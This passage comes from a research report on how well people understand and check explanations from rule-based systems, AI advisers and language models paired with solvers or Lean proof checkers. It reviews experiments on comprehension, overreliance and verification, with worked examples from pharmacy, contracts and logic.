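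The harm may also depend on memory. Participants could not consult the explanation during the final test, so someone who remembered only half of the three-move strategy could use only that half. A physician, by contrast, can keep MYCIN's trace on the screen while deciding. Long traces could still confuse the physician, but this experiment does not show that they would.

Teaching the parts in order of increasing complexity may raise the limit. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood more when they learned concepts in this order. Some rediscovered a divide-and-conquer strategy, which solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

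### How length and new concepts slow readers down

When the rules stay in view, complexity seems to slow people down more than it reduces their accuracy. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people a list of if-then rules, some facts about an alien, and a recommended meal or medicine. Participants decided whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules. The study used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or drugs. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of 452.

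Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), mostly the same team, extended the work a year later in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people and analyzed data from 367. Participants did the same checking task and two new ones. In one, they predicted a recommendation from the rules, and in the other, they judged whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

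Both teams wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one feature at a time. The table gives the estimated change in seconds per question. The two figures in each cell come from the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8, +3.3 | +1.0, +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4, +4.6 | +5.9, +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of defining them on separate lines | −15.3, −11.8 | −7.9, −13.0 |
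| One more repetition of each condition | +2.4, +2.1 | +0.9, +1.9 |

In the third row, people were faster with one long line than with several short ones that they had to connect. This surprised both teams, who had expected that defining a concept once and referring to it by name, as programmers normally do, would help readers too. Some of the concepts were arbitrary, though. In one example, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. A pharmacist who reads "on a blood thinner" in the pharmacy program's trace already knows what it means.

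Accuracy changed much less. In the later study, no change to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the earlier study, longer lists made people slightly less accurate in the medicine version, while more new concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because people slowed down and concentrated.

These results probably understate how often complex rules lead to mistakes. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which removed more than half of the people recruited for the later study. A clinician with patients waiting might not spend the extra 20 seconds that participants took when Lage and colleagues added several new concepts.

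The type of question affected accuracy more than the rules did. In the experiments on length, people could see all the rules, but their odds of correctly answering a question about a changed fact were roughly a fifth to a quarter of their odds for a simple prediction, which only required following the rules forward. This matters for oversight because asking what would have changed a piece of advice is a good way to check it. For example, a pharmacist might ask whether the program would still clear ibuprofen if the drug required a prescription.

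### Why and why not

A program can itself answer questions about why it did or didn't reach a conclusion. MYCIN, for example, explained why it had ruled out streptococcus. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested how well such explanations work. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's decisions with different kinds of automatic explanation, then took a test on how the system worked.

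According to Muggleton and colleagues' summary, explanations of why the system did something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately. This may be because a "why not" answer describes a path the system did not take, so the reader has to combine it with the actual path to see how the system works. A "why not" answer can still be the right one for a physician who has a particular alternative in mind. The experiment tested people's general understanding of the system, not this use.

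### Proofs as lists, trees and text

Proofs in description logic are the closest modern counterpart to MYCIN's trace. Description logic is a family of formal languages for defining concepts and how they relate. Specialists use it to build ontologies, which are large formal vocabularies in fields such as medicine. A program called a reasoner then derives consequences, some of which surprise the people who wrote the definitions.

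The usual explanation in this field is called a justification, meaning a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows. It includes no intermediate steps and no reasons to believe the statements. The rest of this report uses the word in a different sense.

A justification can be very short and still hard to understand. Suppose an ontology defines a medicine as "mild" if every interaction on its record is minor, and states that a new medicine has no interactions on its record. The reasoner will conclude that the new medicine is mild, because a statement about "every interaction" is automatically true when there are none. A reader could study the two statements for some time without seeing this. Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied which features of a justification make it hard to understand, including the kinds of logical expression it contains.

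*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt, Hirsch and several colleagues, notes that readers may need a fuller proof when the inference is complex or they lack expertise. The researchers ran a series of studies that compared proofs drawn as trees with proofs written as text, and varied the proofs' length, their interactivity and the shape of their formulas. They expected different groups of users to understand different formats better, but found no evidence for this. Most participants preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but this preference did not correspond to better performance on the tests.

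That result casts some doubt on research that relies on users' opinions. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often worked with description logics. They found shorter proofs with simpler steps easier, but otherwise disagreed about which proofs were best. The researchers concluded that software should offer several kinds of proof. Ten people's opinions cannot establish which proofs people understand, though the advice is reasonable for keeping users happy.

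Researchers can also measure a proof without asking anyone. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares proofs from three sets of inference rules by several such measures. One is size, the number of statements in the proof. Cutwidth reflects how many statements a reader has to keep in mind when reading the proof from top to bottom in the best possible order. A "bushiness" score is 1 for a proof that runs in a straight line and 31/5 = 6.2 for a five-level tree in which every step has two premises.

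The pharmacy program's trace has eight statements (facts, rules and conclusions) on three levels, so its bushiness is 8/3, or about 2.7. Its reader has to remember the conclusion of step 1 while working through step 2, because step 3 uses both conclusions. Two proofs with the same number of lines can differ greatly in how much the reader has to remember. These measures are plausible guides to difficulty, but they are calculated from the proof alone, so a proof gets the same score whether its reader is a logician or a beginner.

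### Feeling that one understands

People often misjudge their own comprehension. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to explain in writing how each device worked, and then to rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including procedures and the plots of films.

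One of their suggested causes is that when people can see the parts of a device, they may mistake what they can work out by looking at it for something they already know. Someone who reads a clear trace could make the same mistake, and discover it only when asked to predict the program's next decision without the trace. On the other hand, a trace is a sequence of steps, like a procedure, and people judged their knowledge of procedures more accurately than their knowledge of devices.

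In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of understanding in people who used AI explanations. They studied 40 participants with a researcher present and another 107 online. The explanations showed how much each factor had raised or lowered a single prediction, and participants had to work out for themselves how the system worked overall. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. These explanations contained no rules or derivations, so the size of the effect may be different for traces. Researchers could easily use the same method with traces by asking readers to rate their understanding before and after a prediction test.

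In their experiments with aliens, Lage and colleagues also found that people's ratings of difficulty did not match their accuracy. People rated rules as harder to use when the rules had more lines or more new concepts, but neither measurably reduced accuracy. The ratings followed response time instead, perhaps because slower tasks took more effort, or because participants recruited online earn more per hour when they finish faster. A designer who shortened a trace until users were satisfied would probably save them time, but could not assume that they understood it better.

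### What the reader already knows

A more recent experiment suggests that the same explanation can help some readers and not others. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A program learned the strategy as logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short explanations written by experts, and 40 learned from practice alone.

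Participants then chose which test to run first in new circuits and in similar problems about blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. Their scores depended on how much information the test would provide. For example, with eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits.

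Neither the experts' short explanations nor the language models' longer ones had a significant effect on any of the three types of problem. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations raised scores on the circuits by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone (d = 1.08, p = 0.046), while the language models' explanations made no difference. This is only weak evidence, because the subgroup analysis was exploratory and the result barely reached significance.

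The experiment also casts doubt on using language models' ratings of explanations as a substitute for testing people. Three language models, two of which had helped write the new explanations, rated them higher than the templates from earlier experiments, including the Island Game. Yet the new explanations did not help people, while the templates had helped in some cases.

Other comparisons also suggest that background knowledge matters. Before their main experiments, Muggleton and colleagues tried the family relations on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a stronger background in logic than the later participants. Thirteen answered each question correctly, and most could name the relations even when the rules used meaningless codes. The later participants were different students, so knowledge of logic may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

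The experiments give the strongest evidence that people understand a derivation better when it uses concepts they already have, and worse when they must follow a rule that refers to itself or look several moves ahead. Longer derivations mainly take more time to follow, as long as readers can see the rules and aren't in a hurry. There is less evidence on layout, but it suggests that trees and text differ more in how much people like them than in how well people understand them.

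A designer therefore cannot tell from a trace alone how hard it will be to read. "Gram-negative rod" is a single familiar idea to a specialist in infections, but a newcomer has to learn what a gram stain is, what a negative result means and why the shape matters. MYCIN's Rule 037 therefore takes the newcomer much more work to understand, even though both readers see the same text.

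## Experiments on catching wrong advice with rule-based explanations

Several experiments have shown people a program's advice, which was sometimes wrong, along with explanations that gave if-then rules or the program's calculation. Most of these explanations had a single step, so they were simpler than a derivation trace, but they stated the program's reasons just as explicitly.

### Insulin advice with the wrong thresholds

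In *Evaluating XAI* ("explainable AI", 2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had diabetes and to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictional program advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group saw only this advice, a second also saw a rule with the threshold at which the advice would have changed, and a third saw the advice with two similar past cases.

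The first experiment, with 45 people, tested comprehension. After 18 practice cases, the group with rules was better at naming the factor that had decided the advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. It also rated its own understanding higher than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their predictions (−.007).

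The second experiment, with another 45 people, included wrong advice because some of the program's rules were now false. For example, the correct rule was to raise the dose when the temperature was above 26°C, but the program's threshold was 31°C. An explanation that stated this threshold showed the error, much as the pharmacy program's trace showed Rule 2. Participants could learn about such errors from 18 practice cases, where they found out after each decision whether it was correct. The program was wrong in six of these cases.

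In the 30 test cases that followed, both groups with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The increase in following advice among those shown rules was barely significant (p = 0.049) and depends on excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

Van der Waa and colleagues did not report right and wrong advice separately, but their two measures are enough to work out the split. Suppose the test cases had the same mix as the practice cases, with 20 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice. There were only two possible doses, so rejecting wrong advice always led to the correct decision. If someone followed the advice *F* times and made *C* correct decisions, then

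right advice accepted = (*F* + *C* − 10) / 2

wrong advice accepted = (*F* − *C* + 10) / 2.

For example, someone who follows the advice 20 times and makes 20 correct decisions has accepted 15 pieces of right advice and 5 of wrong advice. If an explanation leads them to follow it 24 times, and they still make 20 correct decisions, they have accepted 17 pieces of right advice and 7 of wrong advice. The share of right advice they accept rises from 75% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice rises from 50% to 70%.

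These figures are invented, but whenever people follow more advice without making more correct decisions, half of the extra advice they follow must be wrong. The groups with explanations did make slightly more correct decisions, so slightly more than half of the extra advice they followed may have been correct.

Several participants said afterward that they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations and wanted to know why a rule held. Clancey had the same difficulty with the tetracycline rule. Knowing the reason might also have helped participants catch errors, because someone who knew how heat affects the need for insulin could have questioned the threshold.

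### Stock-trading advice with a rule attached

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, tested 184 people with little or no trading experience. Each made four decisions about buying or selling stocks and earned 50 pence for every correct one. For each decision, participants saw price charts, advice from a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) and the model's confidence in that advice. Three of the four tasks also included an explanation.

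One kind of explanation was a rule that another algorithm extracted from the forest. The rule listed the market indicators that contributed most to the advice, with a threshold for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was wrong about half the time, whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

The table shows how often people accepted the advice with and without the rule. Cau and colleagues report some of these percentages. The rest are calculated from their statistical model, which reproduces the observed percentages because it has a separate term for every combination of conditions.

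| AI's confidence | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions, if half the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (75–90%) | None | 39% | 63% | 38% |
| High (75–90%) | Rule | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Low (12–55%) | None | 46% | 37% | 55% |
| Low (12–55%) | Rule | 39% | 55% | 42% |

When the AI was confident, the rule raised the share of correct decisions by about 12 percentage points. People accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. When the AI was not confident, the rule lowered the share of correct decisions by about 13 points. Averaged over both levels of confidence, people made correct decisions about 46% of the time, both with and without the rule.

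Cau and colleagues conclude that rules are suitable for producing appropriate trust in a confident AI. But their table shows that people given a rule and a confident AI accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, so they were not distinguishing between them. Their 50% looks good only compared with the 38% for people without an explanation, who accepted wrong advice much more often than right advice. This odd result may be partly chance, because each acceptance rate is based on an average of only 46 decisions. The price charts may also have misled people in some cases.

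The displayed confidence was also misleading. Participants saw figures of 75% to 90% on advice that was wrong half the time, so anyone who believed the figures would have relied on the advice too much. In ordinary use, the forest was right about 71% of the time, so a novice who always followed its advice without reading anything else would have done better than any group in the table.

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues also ran two larger studies with easier tasks, reported in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023). They asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and another 665 to judge whether a review was good, average or bad. They call one explanation style deductive, but it resembled a derivation less than the trading rule did. For digits it was a sentence generated by a neural network, and for reviews it was a list of influential words with their weights.

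With digits, this explanation reduced people's odds of answering correctly when the AI was confident, to about 0.3 times the odds without an explanation (p = 0.034). The researchers attribute the decline mainly to cases where the AI was wrong. With reviews, the explanation had no significant effect on correct answers, but when the AI was uncertain, people's odds of agreeing with it were about 2.7 times as high with the explanation as without it.

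People also took much longer with the deductive explanation. The average time rose from 103 to 213 seconds for digits and from 99 to 263 seconds for reviews. Some of the increase probably came from extra questions, since only people who had seen an explanation were asked to judge how confident the AI was. Across all the explanation styles, they recognized only about 22% of the cases in which the AI was uncertain.

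### A visible formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people a program's whole calculation helps them catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. The simplest version of the formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

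Some participants saw this formula and others saw only its result. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behavior came from seeing the calculation.

The formula worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments but failed for unusual ones. In one test case, it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, though few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms. Anyone shown the formula could see why its prediction was too high.

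The visible two-part formula improved comprehension, in that people who saw it were better than the other groups at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, copying the formula's prediction would have improved people's estimates, but those who saw the two-part formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the output of a longer formula. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). They also made worse estimates for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

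Participants estimated prices instead of accepting or rejecting advice, so there is no count of correct decisions. Still, seeing the formula did not help them when the advice was good and hurt them when it was bad. A second experiment with 750 people, using lower prices typical of the whole country, gave similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people studying the formula may not have noticed that the apartment was strange. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants had to guess the formula's prediction before seeing it, and those who understood the formula guessed a price that was too high. Overload is the more likely cause, because showing the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to make this guess.

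The visible formula helped the researchers themselves, who could see that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms and used this to design the test apartments. MYCIN's developers likewise benefited from its explanations when debugging. People looking for a program's weaknesses read its rules differently from people who have to price one apartment after another.

### Whether expertise protects people

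The participants in these experiments were mostly novices, and the evidence is mixed on whether experts do better. *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) compared novices and experts making professional judgments with a knowledge-based system. Experts followed the system's recommendation more closely the more explanations of it they used.

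Like other findings about acceptance, this finding doesn't show whether the experts' judgment improved. Experts who already agreed with the system may also have been more willing to read its explanations.

By contrast, *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) found that a knowledge-based system persuaded experts less easily than novices. The experts were more critical and more involved when the subject was in their own field. These traits are desirable in an overseer, although resisting persuasion is useful only when the advice is wrong.

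*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports a more favorable result. In its experiment, people who consulted explanations more often also solved problems better, and there was some evidence that this link was stronger when the user and the system had to cooperate to find the answer. But people chose how often to consult the explanations, so diligence may explain both the frequent consulting and the better performance.

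### The verification thesis

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's advice. In their example, an AI says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

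Fok and Weld compare this with computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The AI finds a solution and the person checks it. The pair can then outperform both the AI and the person working alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Adding a human check never achieved this in the earlier example of 100 decisions.

Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments.

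| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but people also achieved it with only the advice and a confidence score |

The contrast is striking, but Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already known, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count a written rationale for a logic question as not allowing verification, although a reader can in principle check its steps. None of the explanations they list is a rule-based derivation, so the table does not directly test the thesis on traces.

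The thesis fits the experiments above. People cannot learn from a rule about market indicators whether a stock will rise next week. The apartment formula shows how the program arrived at a price but provides no evidence that a buyer would pay it. The insulin rules were a little easier to check, since participants could compare the thresholds with what they had learned in practice, but six wrong cases gave them little evidence to use.

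Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to these decisions. A drawn path through the maze is equally useful whether or not the AI used it to reach its answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a system or predict how it will handle new cases. Their argument supports Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations when the reader only has to judge the case at hand. A regulator who wants to know whether the program will be right on future cases has more reason to insist on a faithful trace.

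### The cost of checking

People do not always check an AI's advice, even when an explanation makes checking possible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. Their experiments, in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, support this account. When the task was harder, people used explanations more and overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. People also overrelied less when correct answers earned a bonus.

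A simple calculation shows how the choice works. Suppose that a program's advice is wrong 20% of the time, that reading the trace reveals half of the errors, and that each undetected error costs the reader an hour of extra work. Reading a trace then saves an average of

0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes.

Reading the trace is worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. If the program improves until only 2% of its advice is wrong, reading the trace saves an average of 36 seconds. A sensible reader will then read only the shortest traces, and the remaining errors will go uncaught.

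This is a problem for oversight because the reader is often not the person harmed by the error. When a patient has a bleed, the patient suffers far more than the pharmacist, who loses some time. If people overrely for the reasons Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, telling them to be careful will reduce overreliance less than making the check quicker or giving them a stake in the result.

The account probably applies to newer systems too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept a language model's output without verifying it when a task demands too much of either.

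### A false premise and an invalid step

The two accounts make different predictions for different errors in a derivation. The pharmacy program's false premise was Rule 2, that a medicine available without a prescription does not raise the risk of bleeding. The program would instead make an invalid step if a bug caused it to apply Rule 3 after checking only one of its two conditions. The trace would then go straight from "the patient is on a blood thinner" to "bleeding is no reason to withhold ibuprofen", without stating that ibuprofen is safe.

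| | False premise | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader needs | Knowledge of medicines | Care in comparing the step with its rule |
| Cost of checking | Low for a pharmacist, high for a newcomer | Low for one step, but it grows with the length of the trace |
| When a rule-based program makes the error | Whenever a rule or an entry is false | Only when the interpreter has a fault |

By Fok and Weld's standard, almost any careful reader can use the trace to verify that a step is valid, but a trainee can't use it to verify that Rule 2 is correct.

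The trace may still save the trainee some effort. Without it, they would have to think of asking whether ibuprofen affects bleeding. The trace shows them that this matters, so they can look it up. But they don't know in advance which rule is false, so they would have to look up all three. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, they will do this only if the risk seems high enough, and a trainee who believes the program is usually right will see little risk.

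A derivation trace makes it easiest to check whether each step is valid. But a rule-based program that applies rules mechanically seldom takes an invalid step, and another program could check the steps more reliably than a person. People are needed mainly to check the premises, and the trace helps them least with that.

A person who finds either error also can't conclude that the decision is wrong. Rule 2, for example, led to the right advice about loratadine. Similarly, if the path an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, a different path may still reach the exit.

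### Deciding first, warnings and selective display

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' later experiments tested two remedies. In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the formula or its predictions. In the fourth, some people saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table compares people who could see the formula with people who could not, on how well they corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment.

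| Condition | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|
| No remedy, first experiment | Worse correction (p = 0.003) |
| No remedy, second experiment | Worse correction (p < 0.001) |
| Own estimate first, third experiment | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| No warning, fourth experiment | Worse correction (p < 0.001) |
| Warning, fourth experiment | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

With either remedy, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the error, but it did not make them better. The warning improved estimates overall, including those of people who never saw the formula.

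Asking people for their own estimate first follows the same idea as ONCOCIN, which hid its plan until the physician had entered one. The approach may work less well in daily use than in this experiment. In a pilot version, people estimated apartments one at a time and saw the formula's prediction after each estimate. Those who saw the simple formula soon began to give first estimates closer to its predictions, before seeing them. The researchers therefore collected all 12 first estimates before introducing the formula. A pharmacist who uses a program every day cannot make all their judgments before seeing any of its advice, and their first judgments may gradually come to resemble the program's.

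The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice by dividing the change in each person's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the formula's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 scores 0.25. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw the simple formula and people who saw only the output of the longer one.

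Warnings have a different limitation because someone or something must first recognize the unusual case. The researchers knew the apartment was strange because they had designed it. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases, but it could miss kinds of strangeness that nobody anticipated. A rule-based program could at least warn users when none of its rules used a fact they entered, such as the kidney disease in the pharmacy example.

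Another option is to hide the formula until the user asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this to reduce overload, but they did not test it. Many users would probably never see the formula, since people seldom open explanations that take effort to reach.

The results of Cau and colleagues' trading study suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident. Based on the figures in the trading table, people would then have made about 53% of decisions correctly, compared with 46% if they always or never saw the rule. But this estimate comes from the same data that suggested the policy, so it needs testing on new data. The team's digit study is evidence against adopting the policy generally, because the harm from the deductive explanation there occurred when the AI was confident. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, a later paper on loan approval and hiring, Cau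 and Spano still call it unclear whether particular types of explanation consistently help people make better decisions.

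## Language models that hand their reasoning to a solver or proof checker

A language model paired with a solver usually writes new premises for each question, so nobody can vet them beforehand. MYCIN, by contrast, used the same rules in every consultation, so an expert who found a false one could correct it for all later patients.

The solver cannot detect errors in autoformalization, the model's translation of a text such as a contract into formal language, because it receives only the translation and not the original text.

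### A contract clause with its deadline reversed

Suppose a company rents software under a contract that renews automatically every December 31. Clause 12 allows either party to end the contract on the renewal date by giving notice "at least 60 days before it". The company gives notice on December 1, 30 days before the renewal date, and asks the system whether the contract will end.

Clause 12 requires *d* ≥ 60, where *d* is the number of days between the notice and the renewal date. The language model writes *d* ≤ 60 instead, as if the clause had said "within 60 days". The solver then produces this trace.

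| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company gave notice 30 days before the renewal date | The company's letter |
| 2 | If a party gives notice 60 days or fewer before the renewal date, the agreement ends on that date | Clause 12 |
| 3 | 30 is no more than 60 | Arithmetic |
| 4 | The agreement ends on the renewal date | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |

The derivation is valid, but its conclusion is wrong. The notice came 30 days too late, so the company will have to pay for another year. With the correct rule, the solver could not have derived step 4.

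A reader can find this mistake just by reading clause 12, whereas finding the false rule about ibuprofen took some knowledge of pharmacology. Step 2 is easy to verify by Fok and Weld's standard if the system prints the clause beside it. The trace above prints only a reference to the clause, which may reassure readers who never look it up.

### What the solver adds

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, measured the benefit of the solver separately from that of checking its premises. One test has 240 legal questions, each requiring a chain of two to four rules. In some questions, a link in the middle of the chain is missing, so the conclusion does not follow.

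| Method | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Language model given the relevant source text | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Language model and solver | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Language model, solver and controls on premises | 97.1% | 98.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions of each kind. If that was the split, the language model with the source text answered every complete-chain question correctly and made all 29 of its mistakes on broken chains. In each of the 12 failures Li and colleagues examined from methods without CPUNeSy's solver, the method had skipped exactly one link. Giving the model two to three times as much reasoning did not raise its score on broken chains above 80%.

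Invalid reasoning steps are rare in rule-based programs but common enough in language models to matter, and a model's fluent prose can make them hard to notice. A solver prevents them without any help from a reader, which is probably the best reason to use one.

The gain depends on the task, and this test was built to require long derivations. Li and colleagues also tested their system on ContractNLI, a public set of questions about what contracts imply, and counted every withheld answer as wrong. With a language model called Seed, the full system answered 81.4% correctly, compared with 79.6% for the model's own chain of thought. With DeepSeek, another language model, the full system answered only 70.9% correctly, compared with 79.9% for chain of thought, largely because it withheld a fifth of its answers.

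### Checking premises against their source

CPUNeSy restricts what the language model may write. For instance, the model may not enter "the agreement ends" as a fact, because only a rule should produce that conclusion. The system also has the model translate the text twice, and answers only if both translations lead to the same result.

Comparing the answers from two translations catches most random slips but misses consistent misreadings. For example, if a model always reads "at least 60 days before" in clause 12 as "within 60 days", both translations will contain the same error and the answers will agree. Suppose that a model slips at random in 10% of its translations and misreads another 5% of clauses the same way every time. Both translations will contain a random slip in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the system will withhold some of those because the answers differ. It will catch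 none of the consistent misreadings.

Li and colleagues therefore added another check on ContractNLI, in which a language model compares the facts behind each answer with the contract. They kept the translations fixed, so their results isolate the effect of this check on answers that had already passed both votes.

| Language model | Wrong answers that survived | Wrong answers the check withheld | Right answers the check withheld |
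|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 252 | 63 (25%) | 51 |
| Seed | 128 | 8 (6%) | 14 |

The check's value depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. With DeepSeek, the check replaced 63 wrong answers and 51 right ones with 114 refusals. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times (114/63) as much harm as a refusal. For Seed, the threshold is 2.75 (22/8). A company about to miss a deadline would probably accept either ratio.

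Most of the wrong answers remained after the check. About 11% of the DeepSeek system's answers were wrong, even though the solver had derived them by valid steps. The checker is also a language model, and Li and colleagues warn that it can share the translator's bias. Shared errors also lowered the system's score on the 240 legal questions. With DeepSeek and with a fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, it scored 7.9 percentage points below the better of the two methods without a solver.

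### Proving an argument one step at a time

Translating a whole problem at once is fragile, because a single faulty clause can stop the solver from running. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) has a language model reason in English and checks each step separately. The model lists its steps, names the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". The system translates each step on its own, and a theorem prover searches for a proof of that step from its stated supports. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover also tries to settle the question, using the premises and the steps it has proved.

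Canoğlu and Qara tested this with five language models on four sets of logic problems. On the two hardest sets, the method averaged 88.4% and 78.8%, about five points above the best competing method on each. The prover accepted about 93% of the steps on the three sets that allow "uncertain" as an answer. More usefully for an overseer, the models' answers before any repair were more accurate when the prover had accepted every step.

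| Problem set | Accuracy when the prover accepted every step | Accuracy when it accepted only some |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 87.4% | 78.5% |
| ProofWriter | 91.3% | 65.5% |
| ProverQA | 65.3% | 57.1% |

The share of proved steps is therefore a sign of reliability that people can use without knowing the right answer. It is a weak sign on ProverQA, where the model's answer was wrong about a third of the time even when every step had passed. The models tended to take sound steps but stop too early. On that set, they answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the problems that had a definite answer. Someone who sees a tick beside every step should still check that the last step answers the question.

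Rejected steps are also hard to interpret. The prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of steps that combined several inferences or restated something in other words. Some of the rejected steps may be reasonable but hard to translate for the prover. A reader who treated every rejection as an error would raise many false alarms.

Translation errors caused most of the prover's own mistakes too. It changed 378 "uncertain" answers, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from translations that contradicted themselves. One cause of these contradictions was that the translation treated "either ... or" as allowing both options when the original text allowed only one.

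For example, a shop might say that members who use either a coupon or a gift card pay for delivery, but members who use both get it free. If the translation lets "either ... or" include both, a member who uses both must pay for delivery and also must not pay. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If she pays, then "she pays or the shop is on the moon" is true, and since she also does not pay, the shop must be on the moon. An attentive reader could catch this from the trace alone, because it uses both a statement and its opposite. A program could also check for contradictions before accepting any proof.

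### When the derivation is certain

Mathematicians have gone furthest in making derivations reliable. Many now use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

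Even a kernel can have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several different programs. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency. Its creator, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026.

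That proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Reading it at one line per second would take about 197 days without a break, but nobody has to read it all to know what it proves. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. Lean's main library already defined the function, so a mathematician can check the statement quickly and let the kernels check the proof.

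The statement is much harder to check when it depends on long new definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five experts reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

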